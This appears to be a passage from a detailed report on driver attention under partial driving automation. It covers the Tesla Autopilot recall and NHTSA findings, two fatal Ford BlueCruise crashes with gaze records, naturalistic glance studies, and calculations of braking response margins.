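Comparisons between manufacturers are even weaker. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the national total, while nine other companies submitted fewer than ten each. The NTSB attributes much of this gap to Tesla's automatic reporting and thinks crashes involving Level 2 systems are probably underreported. NHTSA says it did not rely on a simple comparison of report counts. It also tested the cars and found that Autopilot resisted a driver's attempts to adjust the steering and then switched its own steering off, whereas the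 other systems tested paused and resumed. NHTSA thinks Autopilot's design discourages drivers from taking part in the driving.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has long argued that the crashes should be weighed against all the trips that end safely. After the Culver City findings, it told Fortune (2019) that owners had driven billions of miles on Autopilot and that its data showed they were safer than drivers without assistance. The first point, about mileage, is a fair objection to any argument based on crashes alone.

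Tesla's safety comparison omits most of the less severe crashes, because the company usually publishes its rates as miles driven per airbag or similar deployment. Its automatic steering is also meant for controlled-access highways, where crashes per mile are less frequent whoever is driving. A fairer test compares similar cars. The NTSB cites a 2024 study of Nissan and BMW models by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers. Cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than the same or similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic braking. The study did not include Teslas, but it suggests that partial automation adds convenience more than safety.

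On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those with automatic steering that it had sold in the United States. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver is the operator of the car, must keep both hands on the wheel and the road in view, and must intervene when necessary. Tesla accepted in the report that in some circumstances the system's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars voluntarily to resolve the investigation.

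In its closing documents, NHTSA says that its findings align with Tesla's conclusion in the filing, but it doesn't mention that the two disagree about responsibility. Both accept that some drivers stop supervising and that the controls may not prevent it. Tesla holds that a driver who stops watching is misusing a product with clear instructions, while NHTSA considers the misuse foreseeable because Autopilot's capabilities inspired confidence and the system required little of the driver. The agency describes the result as "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

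The crash data support NHTSA's point that drivers could satisfy Autopilot's requirements and still fail to notice or act on a hazard that was visible for five seconds or more. This is evidence against relying on the prompts as a safeguard, regardless of whether the drivers were also at fault.

### Whether the recall worked

The recall was a software update. It made the alerts larger, added checks on the driver's attention just after Autopilot came on and near traffic lights and similar controls off the highway, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. It also offered a setting that turned off cruise control along with the steering when a driver overrode Autopilot, to prevent the confusion that had led to the accidental switch-offs.

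NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the update on the day it closed the old inquiry. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in updated cars, the agency's preliminary tests, and the fact that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That part was the new setting for overrides, which NHTSA's testers found a driver could change while the car was moving.

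NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla dated 6 May, counts 20 crashes in updated cars. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. The proportions were almost the same in the earlier 467 crashes, of which 45% were frontal. The update evidently eliminated none of the three types, but 20 crashes without a mileage figure are not enough to tell whether such crashes had become rarer.

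The letter also reports a test in which NHTSA covered the cabin camera, which newer Teslas use to monitor the driver. The agency could find no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the update. The result is relevant to cars that have no cabin camera and still depend on torque, but it does not show how well the update works when the camera has a clear view of the driver's face.

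To measure the update's effect on crashes, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly distance driven on Autopilot with and without the update, and for the number of warnings. The distances, which the review of 956 reports lacked, would let the agency compare crash rates instead of counting crashes. That comparison alone would not establish the update's effect, because drivers and software also change over time.

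By January 2026, 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, had received the software update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The report does not measure whether drivers watch the road more than they did before the update.

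## Two Ford crashes with recorded eye movements

NHTSA's tables show that many Tesla drivers failed to act, but don't show where they were looking. Investigators had a record of each driver's gaze for the last five seconds before two Fords hit stationary cars in early 2024. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, in a mode that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Drivers still have to watch the road, and a camera on the steering column triggers an alert if they look away for too long.

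### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit. It hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. He had been drinking heavily, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was sparse. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight to the Honda for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), which the Ford covered in about 12 seconds. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on.

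| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | Alert to look at the road |
| About 12 | Honda comes into the line of sight |
| 8 | Second alert to look at the road |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Driver looks at the central screen (1.4 seconds) |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Looks at the road (0.4 seconds) |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Looks at the screen (1.6 seconds) |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Looks at the road (0.4 seconds) |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Looks at the screen (1.0 second) |
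| 0.2 to 0 | Looks at the road (0.2 seconds) |

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road for a total of one second. (An earlier passage in the NTSB report gives a maximum of 0.4 seconds, apparently the length of the longest single look.) He told police that he had been following directions to a charging station and said, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all". He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, though he might have glanced at the screen.

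Police saw no signs of intoxication, and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. A still image from two seconds before impact shows the driver's left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. He was glancing at the screen at the time, and people's eyelids drop when they look down, so the image may not indicate drowsiness.

The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. It added the four seconds in the gaze record to the two longer glances that set off the alerts, each lasting at least five and possibly eight seconds. But the glance behind the first alert began at least 34 seconds before impact, so most of it falls outside the 30-second period. The records show 10 to 13 seconds of looking away within that period. The true total may be higher, because he could have kept looking away after an alert or glanced away too briefly to set one off.

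The second alert came eight seconds before impact, when the Honda had been in view for about four seconds. The car had detected the driver's gaze but not the Honda, and the alert was only an instruction to look ahead, which he could satisfy with a brief look up. It was not a takeover request, so the crash does not show that the five or seven seconds drivers had after such a request in the BMW experiment were too short.

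Earlier in the trip, the driver had twice received a message to put his hands on the wheel as BlueCruise left its hands-free mode. Both times, the car detected his hands within two seconds. Putting a hand on the wheel is easier than avoiding a stopped car, but these responses don't suggest that he was slow to follow a clear instruction.

A woman driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford had swerved around the same Honda. She estimated her speed at 65 to 70 mph and the time between her lane change and the crash at 5 to 15 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the Ford was not directly behind her, so her swerve did not suddenly reveal the Honda to the Ford driver.

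Her escape is evidence that someone driving manually could avoid the Honda. But she described it as narrow, although she had the same long view. An attentive driver might therefore have recognised the danger well after the Honda came into sight, so the 12 seconds are an upper limit on the useful warning.

### What a driver can learn from a short look

With so little traffic around, the main clue that the Honda was stationary was looming, the growth of its image as the Ford approached. This clue is weak at first, because the image doubles in size only when the distance halves. At a steady speed, a car 12 seconds away takes six seconds to look twice as large, then three seconds to double again. When the driver looked at the road from 3.6 to 3.2 seconds before impact, he had 0.4 seconds to notice the Honda's image growing by about an eighth. The image would have stayed the same size if the Honda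 had been travelling at the Ford's speed.

The NTSB used three laboratory studies to judge what he could have seen. The first, *Rapid Holistic Perception and Evasion of Road Hazards* (Wolfe, Seppelt and colleagues, 2020), measured how much video people need to see before they can detect a hazard. According to MIT CSAIL's *Study measures how fast humans react to road hazards*, 49 people watched road scenes on a large screen. Those aged 20 to 25 needed 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard and 388 milliseconds to choose how to avoid it. The NTSB's detection figures differ slightly. It reports that younger viewers were right 80% of the time with about 250 milliseconds of video, and older viewers with about 450.

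These are viewing times, so they don't include the time needed to move a hand or foot. By this standard, the driver's two 0.4-second looks might have been long enough to detect an obvious hazard, such as a car cutting into the lane, while the last look was probably too short. But half of the clips contained a hazard, so viewers had good reason to expect one, unlike a driver approaching a stopped car on an almost empty motorway.

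In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials when only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, according to the NTSB. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined those results with danger ratings from 48 other drivers and found that viewers missed even the most dangerous hazards more often when hazards were rare.

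The 57% miss rate can't be applied directly to real roads. Stopped cars on a motorway are much rarer than one scene in a hundred, which should make drivers miss them more often. But Song and Wolfe show that rarity had a much smaller effect when viewers got no feedback on their answers, and drivers seldom learn about the hazards they overlooked. The study is stronger evidence that expectation affects detection than of the size of that effect in a car.

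Expectation may also shorten takeover times in experiments. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people heard a warning just as a hazard appeared on the screen. They responded after 0.28 seconds on average when every clip contained a hazard and after 1.67 seconds when half did. The two figures come from separate experiments that differed in other ways, so how often hazards appeared may not explain the whole difference. Many takeover experiments resemble the one with a hazard in every clip, because every takeover request comes with a real reason to act.

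The third study the NTSB cites is closest to the San Antonio driver's situation. In a simulator experiment, Horrey and Wickens (2007) had people drive manually while glancing at a display inside the car. On rare occasions, a hazard began to move into their path just as they looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds before they would have hit it. According to the NTSB, drivers who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, drivers took an average of 2 seconds to respond and crashed more often.

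If the San Antonio driver had kept his eyes on the road from 3.6 seconds before impact and responded as quickly as those volunteers, he would have started braking between 2.1 and 1.6 seconds before the Ford would have reached the Honda at its original speed. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, he would have barely stopped in time if he started at 2.1 seconds, and hit the Honda at about 36 mph if he started at 1.6 seconds. These estimates may be optimistic, since a stationary car is harder to recognise as a hazard than one moving into the lane. His best chance of avoiding the crash was in the seven seconds before the gaze record began, when the Honda was already in view.

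The laboratory studies support the NTSB's finding that the driver's looks at the road were too short. They give weaker support to its other finding, that he was distracted because he relied too much on the automation. The NTSB based that finding on the two alerts, his brief looks at the road and evidence that he understood BlueCruise's limits. But people also look at maps while driving manually, and no one has published a record of how this driver behaved when he did the steering himself.

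BlueCruise at least made the long glances easier, since a driver who looks away for five seconds at 75 mph while steering manually is likely to drift out of the lane. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy said she uses adaptive cruise control but avoids automatic lane-centring because "I will get distracted".

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph. The impact pushed the Elantra into a Toyota Prius that had broken down in front of it. The Elantra's driver had stopped to help. He and the Prius driver both died.

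The Ford driver's gaze was recorded as forward throughout the last five seconds, yet she neither braked nor steered. BlueCruise had been on for less than two minutes. Twenty-six seconds before impact, it alerted her to look at the road, and three seconds later her eyes were recorded as back on the road. Like the San Antonio driver, she seems to have responded to an alert about where to look.

She may have been looking at a phone. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her left hand holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Phone records rule out a call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

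In the NTSB's test, a driver sat in a parked car and copied the crash driver's position, though not exactly, because the test driver was three inches taller. The camera system misclassified a look at a phone as a look at the windshield. Without a phone, it correctly classified a look at the top of the wheel as a look at the instruments. The error probably occurred because the phone stuck up far enough to be in line with the road. The test shows that the crash driver could have used a phone without setting off an alert, but not that she did.

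She had also been drinking. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in her blood serum. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided that figure by 1.2. It then added back 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre for each hour since the crash, the rate at which the body typically eliminates alcohol. This gave an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's standard of 0.08. Another test found cannabis, but the collection time was not recorded, so the result is of little use in judging whether cannabis affected her driving.

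The crash is poor evidence about automation because the driver was so drunk that she could have looked straight at a stopped car and responded too late even while driving manually. Since she was looking ahead, she may also have seen the car and expected the Ford to brake, as some of the Gothenburg volunteers did. The NTSB attributes her failure to respond to alcohol, probable phone use and overreliance on the automation, but the available records are not enough to separate their effects.

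It is also uncertain how long the Elantra was visible. On the curved road, the line of sight extended at least 524 feet (160 metres), a distance that takes about five seconds to cover at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her in the same lane may have blocked her view until it swerved around the stopped cars.

Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors detected a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis, in the next lane and just beyond the Elantra. That vehicle must have left the Ford's lane earlier, but the automation module had saved only two seconds of data, so the NTSB could not determine when. The Elantra was therefore in clear view for between just over two seconds and about five. At the lower end, the response margin is close to zero, and even a sober driver watching the road could not have stopped from 71 mph.

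The Genesis driver avoided the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Her swerve shows that a driver could see the stopped cars in time to steer, and it should have warned anyone watching from behind. The swerve is weaker evidence that the Ford driver could have avoided the crash safely at her speed. The driver of a Toyota Corolla in the centre lane also noticed a stopped car and said its hazard lights were on.

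The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had an adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and begin to avoid it, but its supporting analysis describes an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge her conduct, because speeding helped cause the crash. It does not establish that an attentive driver travelling at 71 mph would have had enough time.

### How the camera decides that a driver is attentive

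BlueCruise counts a driver as distracted after five seconds of looking away from the road. It then displays a message and sounds a chime, but if the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still does not look back at the road, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes.

A 0.2-second glance ahead was normally enough to restart the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could indefinitely alternate between looking away for 4.8 seconds and ahead for 0.2 seconds, spending 96% of the time looking away without triggering an alert.

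The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen in the last five seconds before the crash were much shorter than that, and each was within the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines recommend for glances at in-car devices. Because the timer kept restarting, the system classified him as attentive until the crash, with medium to high confidence.

The NTSB compared Ford's system with the stricter requirements that the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) sets for cars seeking its top safety rating.

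| | Ford's system in the crashed cars | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detect 10 seconds away within 30 seconds |
| Look at the road that restarts the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | Not detected | Detect, including a phone held at set positions on the wheel |

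Under the three-second rule, the alert that came eight seconds before the San Antonio crash would have come two to five seconds sooner, around the time the Honda came into view. The driver would have had longer to respond, but he could also have glanced up and gone back to the screen, as he apparently did after the actual alert.

It is harder to tell whether the rule on repeated glances would have helped, because the gaze record doesn't cover the three seconds after the second alert. None of his last three looks at the road was long enough to restart Euro NCAP's clock. But if he watched the road for two of the unrecorded seconds, the clock would have restarted, and the four seconds he later spent looking at the screen would not have triggered a warning. Otherwise, a warning would probably have come before the crash, though perhaps too late for him to stop.

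A system that met Euro NCAP's phone requirement might not have flagged the Philadelphia driver either. The NTSB describes the requirement as covering positions on the wheel from 9 to 11 o'clock and from 1 to 3 o'clock. The object in her hand was near the top of the wheel, between those two areas.

The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024, and the requirement is due to cover all new vehicles in July 2026. The United States has no equivalent standard. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. NHTSA later reported that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA could write a standard alone.

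In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require driver-monitoring systems in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving. The systems would have to count repeated short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and time their alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

The NTSB considers BlueCruise's combination of gaze and steering-wheel monitoring better than relying on steering torque alone, and both Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated BlueCruise favourably against other manufacturers' systems. Some cars with those other systems may therefore monitor their drivers less closely than the two Fords that crashed.

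Better gaze monitoring would not protect a driver who looks ahead but fails to respond. That driver needs the car to brake, and neither Ford braked automatically. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five, and automatic braking required a five. The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if the driver received it.

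From September 2029, a US rule will require automatic brakes on most new cars to prevent collisions with stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not slow the car by any set amount. The NTSB estimates that a car travelling at 74 mph would need to start braking hard 146 feet (45 metres) from a stationary vehicle to slow to about 39 mph before impact. According to research the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

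## Drivers observed in everyday use of automation

The San Antonio driver looked at a screen for four of the five seconds before the crash. If many drivers using partial automation do the same without crashing, his glances alone don't explain the crash. Crash files can't show how common such glances are because they leave out uneventful trips, and a half-hour test-track session is too short to show how people behave once they are used to the car.

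Naturalistic driving studies help to fill this gap. Researchers fit a car with cameras and data recorders, and someone uses it for commuting and errands, without any staged hazards. Analysts then label the video to show where the driver was looking or what the driver was holding. This gives a base rate for looking away, against which a crash can be compared.

### Where drivers look with automation on

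Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, observed ten people who drove a Tesla Model S for a week on their commute along a busy interstate. The drivers could use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. They spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances, and their longest total time looking away within a cluster of glances also increased. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may make drivers more willing to take unusually long glances away from the road.

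Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, studied 290 occasions when drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on a highway, with no emergency. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off, and fewer of them were related to driving. The longest and most frequent were downwards or towards the centre screen, and 22% of these exceeded NHTSA's two-second guideline. Glances at the road lasted about as long as in manual driving, so drivers did not compensate for looking away longer by then watching the road for longer. Drivers about to take over may already be paying more attention than usual, so these figures may understate how much they look away mid-journey.

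The same team's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic. The drivers looked down and at the centre screen more as soon as they switched Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32%. Attention can therefore drop immediately, without a long automated drive first. This could help explain the Delray Beach crash, which happened ten seconds after the driver switched Autopilot on, although nobody knows where that driver was looking.

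*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* compares periods when automation was on with periods when it was available but off. The 19 drivers, from a naturalistic study in Virginia, spent more time looking away and were more likely to browse on their phones when it was on. But they chose when to use it, and may have switched it on when the road was easy and they could look away with little risk anyway, so the comparison only partly separates the effect of the automation from that of the road.

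Some studies found no clear change in where drivers look. In *A Bayesian reference model for visual time-sharing behaviour*, Morando, Victor and Dozza found that automation made little difference to how drivers alternate between looking at the road and looking elsewhere. Drivers kept their eyes on their path about 80% of the time in routine driving. *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (2018) found that the off-road glances of 16 Tesla owners using Autopilot resembled those of manual drivers tuning a radio, but varied more. These results are compatible with Gaspar and Carney's if automation lengthens a few glances and leaves most much as they were. The 2018 study also found no relation between where the owners looked and whether they had their hands on the wheel, which is further evidence against using steering torque to measure attention.

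### How habits change over four weeks

New users may behave differently from owners. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent Volvo S90s to commuters around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to hold the wheel. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) covers the first ten drivers. The longer they used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. With adaptive cruise control alone, such behaviour was no more common than in manual driving.

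Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) analysed those ten drivers again (group A), along with 19 more, in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The preprint, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), gives the share of time drivers spent on tasks needing both eyes and hands, such as using a phone or the car's screen, eating or grooming. The figures cover driving on limited-access roads at more than 25 mph.

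| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B seem to have started cautiously, engaging less in other tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, and then relaxed. Drivers in group C spent about a third of their Pilot Assist time on other tasks from the start. They also drove more than the other groups, their cars had newer software with more insistent warnings to hold the wheel, and their training had emphasised the system's benefits, whereas the earlier groups' training had emphasised its limits. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences.

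The percentages for groups A and B are sensitive to small changes in the data. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving by ten people, so one long meal could have changed it noticeably. In the last two weeks, only group B showed a statistically significant overall difference between Pilot Assist and manual driving. Its drivers mostly ate or groomed more, and they used phones and screens less than before.

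Drivers can also watch the road during a task. In group C, each spell of such activity with Pilot Assist lasted 18 to 19 seconds on average, compared with 10 to 13 seconds in manual driving. But these drivers held a phone for 9% of their total driving time and manipulated one for only 0.5%, and a person can hold a phone without looking at it. The figures show that drivers were often occupied, and therefore slower to get their hands back to the wheel, but not that they looked away for 18 seconds at a time.

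The best-known figure from this research also needs careful interpretation. According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. In the later analysis of the same ten drivers, however, an odds ratio of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, while the odds ratio for the last two weeks compared with the first two is 9.6. Hands-free driving with Pilot Assist rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time, which is less than four minutes in an hour.

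### Learning how long the car will wait

Drivers also learn how the car's alerts work. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time the car judged attention from steering torque, not from its cabin camera. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the cars issued 3,858 reminders to apply force to the wheel.

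In 98% of cases the driver responded while the reminder was still a silent on-screen message, after about three seconds on average. That is close to the average laboratory takeover time, but the driver only had to nudge the wheel to clear the message, and in about half of these cases at least one hand was already on the wheel.

From the first week to the fourth, silent reminders rose from an estimated 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while reminders that escalated to a sound or beyond fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned to respond before the reminders escalated. They also spent more time looking off the road and doing other things. Mueller and colleagues conclude that people learn how long they can do something else before the car alerts them. A manufacturer that saw fewer escalated reminders in its records could therefore conclude that drivers were supervising the car better when they were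 watching the road less.

On 16 occasions, the driver did not respond as required to any stage of the alert, and the car slowed down and locked Autopilot for the rest of the trip. One driver accounted for 12 of these lockouts. They are the closest the study comes to showing a driver who never responds, but some of the drivers may have thought they were doing what the car asked. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video of the hands, the driver was already touching the wheel when the alert began.

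### Takeovers that drivers start themselves

Drivers on real roads often take over without being asked. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) cites evidence that such takeovers are more common than those the car requests.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes the largest recent collection, with 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from openpilot, driver-assistance software that can drive the car or record what the factory system does. About two-thirds of the clips show factory systems. Wang and Zhou excluded turns, lane changes and stops at lights, which left 6,206 takeovers that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

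In cases where the driver braked or steered, 65.6% of the time they began before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This order is unsurprising because braking or steering often switches the automation off. The data contain no takeover times because there was no takeover request or scripted failure to measure from.

The recordings do show what happens after the driver acts. In 2,031 cases, the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the vehicles would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. This delay is not a reaction time, since many drivers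 were already braking, but it shows that the danger may still be growing when a takeover time ends.

Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than a model of human braking predicted. This fits the idea from the adaptive cruise control experiments that drivers tolerate some looming and step in when it exceeds what they expect. The evidence is indirect, because Wang and Zhou fitted the model to how people braked after taking over and could not measure what drivers had expected beforehand.

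Every clip in the collection contains a takeover, so drivers who should have intervened but didn't are missing. The clips also don't record the driver's gaze. NHTSA's crash files, in contrast, omit drivers who intervened in time. Neither source gives the proportion of hazards that drivers miss, and the two can't be combined to estimate it because they cover different cars, roads and distances.

### Reaction times reported to California

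Companies testing automated cars in California once had to report how quickly their operators took control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019). Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. When the system failed, Google's operators took control in an average of 0.83 seconds across 165 cases, and Mercedes-Benz's in an average of 0.84 seconds across 487.

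These averages are less than a third of the laboratory figure of 2.72 seconds. The operators had passed formal training, their job was to watch the road, and the car alerted them. Practice may have helped at Mercedes-Benz, where the automation switched off or the operator took over about once a mile. But at Google this happened about once in 900 miles, and the operators were just as quick.

Reaction times rose slightly as each company's cars covered more miles, and Dixit and colleagues attribute the increase to growing trust. The correlations were only 0.12 and 0.16, and mileage was totalled by company rather than by operator, so changes in staff or software could also explain the increase.

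Under California's rule, timing began when the car alerted the operator to a failure and ended when the operator assumed control. If the car failed to recognise a hazard and gave no alert, no time was recorded. Google separately reported 69 occasions when operators had to take over on their own initiative for safety. After replaying them in a simulator, it judged that 13 would have ended in a collision. Trained operators can therefore catch hazards the car misses, but the reports give no reaction times for these cases. They also give none for a crash in February 2016, when a Google car sideswiped another vehicle with the automation still on. The operator had wrongly expected the other vehicle to give way.

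The California averages could not have predicted the Tempe crash, because they cover only operators who responded to an alert and don't measure how often an operator will be looking down when no alert comes. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late even for an operator who matched the California averages. Once Vasquez, the Tempe operator, looked up, she took about a second to steer, not much longer than the California operators.

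### How unusual the drivers who crashed were

Some of the glances recorded before crashes look ordinary. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at his screen lasted between 1.0 and 1.6 seconds, and more than a fifth of the downward and centre-screen glances in Morando and colleagues' study were longer than two seconds. The driver's earlier glances of at least five seconds, which set off the alerts, are harder to compare with ordinary driving because the published summaries of the glance studies do not report how often glances that long occur. In Gothenburg, 11 of 30 drivers looked away for more than eight seconds when nothing reminded them to watch the road, but that was on an empty test track.

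The Tempe operator appears more extreme than Gaspar and Carney's drivers. She looked down for 34% of the trip, whereas they spent only 13% of their glance time looking anywhere other than the road and the instruments, and that figure includes glances at the mirrors. Even so, her trip looked uneventful for half an hour, and one crash is not enough to determine how many other operators were doing the same.

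The average share of time drivers spend looking away from the road is a poor measure of risk because the length of each glance matters more. Suppose a hazard appears at a random moment, the driver must brake within three seconds, and braking takes one second after looking up, so a driver who is looking away has two seconds to look back. A driver who looks away for two seconds at a time, five times a minute, will always look back in time. A driver who looks away for five seconds at a time, twice a minute, spends the same ten seconds looking away but will be too late if the hazard appears during the first three seconds of either glance, which is 10% of the time. The calculation understates the first driver's risk, since it assumes one look at the road is enough to recognise the hazard.

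Several of these studies suggest that automation lengthens a few glances away from the road and leaves the rest unchanged. If so, it could raise the risk of a crash substantially while barely changing the average glance length. Whether it raises the risk overall is uncertain, because the automation also keeps the car in its lane and slows it for most traffic while the driver is looking away.

The volunteers knew that cameras were recording them, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone. The effect may be modest, because Uber's operator also knew about the camera in her car. Cameras also work poorly in the dark. Reagan and colleagues excluded unclear night-time video, and poor light was one reason Mueller and colleagues had no usable gaze data for 11 of the 16 lockouts. The Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes all happened at night, when tired or drunk drivers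 are also more common.

The glance studies cover far too few miles to include many emergencies. Reagan and colleagues analysed about 8,600 miles of driving, less than half of it with any automation on. Dixit and colleagues put the rate on California's highways at about one reported crash per 2.07 million miles and one death per 108 million. At that crash rate, one crash would be expected in about 240 times as many miles as Reagan and colleagues analysed. The glance studies can therefore show that drivers look away for longer with automation on, but not how many crashes result.

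Most of the results also come from Teslas and one Volvo model that relied on steering torque to monitor attention. Drivers whose car tracks their eyes may take shorter glances, or may learn, like Mueller and colleagues' volunteers, exactly how long they can look away before the car issues a warning.

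## Laboratory times and crash times on one scale

The glance studies show how often drivers look away from the road, but not how long they can look away before a crash becomes unavoidable. That limit, called the response margin, is the longest a driver can wait before braking and still stop short of the hazard.

### Deriving the margin

Suppose a driver travelling at speed *v* first sees a stationary hazard at distance *d* and brakes after *t* seconds. The car covers a distance *vt* before it begins to slow. At a steady deceleration *a*, it then takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is half of *v*, so it covers another *v*²/2*a*. For the car to stop just in time, the two distances must add up to *d*, which gives

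*t* = (*d* − *v*²/2*a*)/*v*

This is the earlier margin formula in another form. It assumes full braking from the first instant, so it is slightly generous to the driver. It also ignores steering, which can save a driver who is too late to stop. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared moves two metres in one second, whereas a driver at 75 mph must start braking more than two seconds before reaching the hazard. But steering needs a free lane, and the Genesis driver who swerved around the stopped cars in Philadelphia lost control.

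In San Antonio, the line of sight was 1,300 feet (396 metres) and the Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph (33.4 metres per second). A reasonable assumption for hard braking on a dry road is 0.7 g (6.9 metres per second squared), at which the Ford would have needed 81 metres to stop. At 74.7 mph, it would have covered the other 315 metres in 9.4 seconds, which is the margin.

In Philadelphia, the line of sight was 524 feet (160 metres) and the speed was 71 mph. The Ford needed 73 metres to stop, and covering the remaining distance at that speed would have taken 2.7 seconds, which is the margin before braking had to begin. At the 45 mph limit, the margin would have been 6.5 seconds. The lower speed increases the time the hazard is visible by less than 60%, from 5.0 to 7.9 seconds, but more than doubles the margin because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

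The 2.7 seconds is an upper limit because the Genesis may have hidden the stopped Elantra for part of the approach, and the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes.

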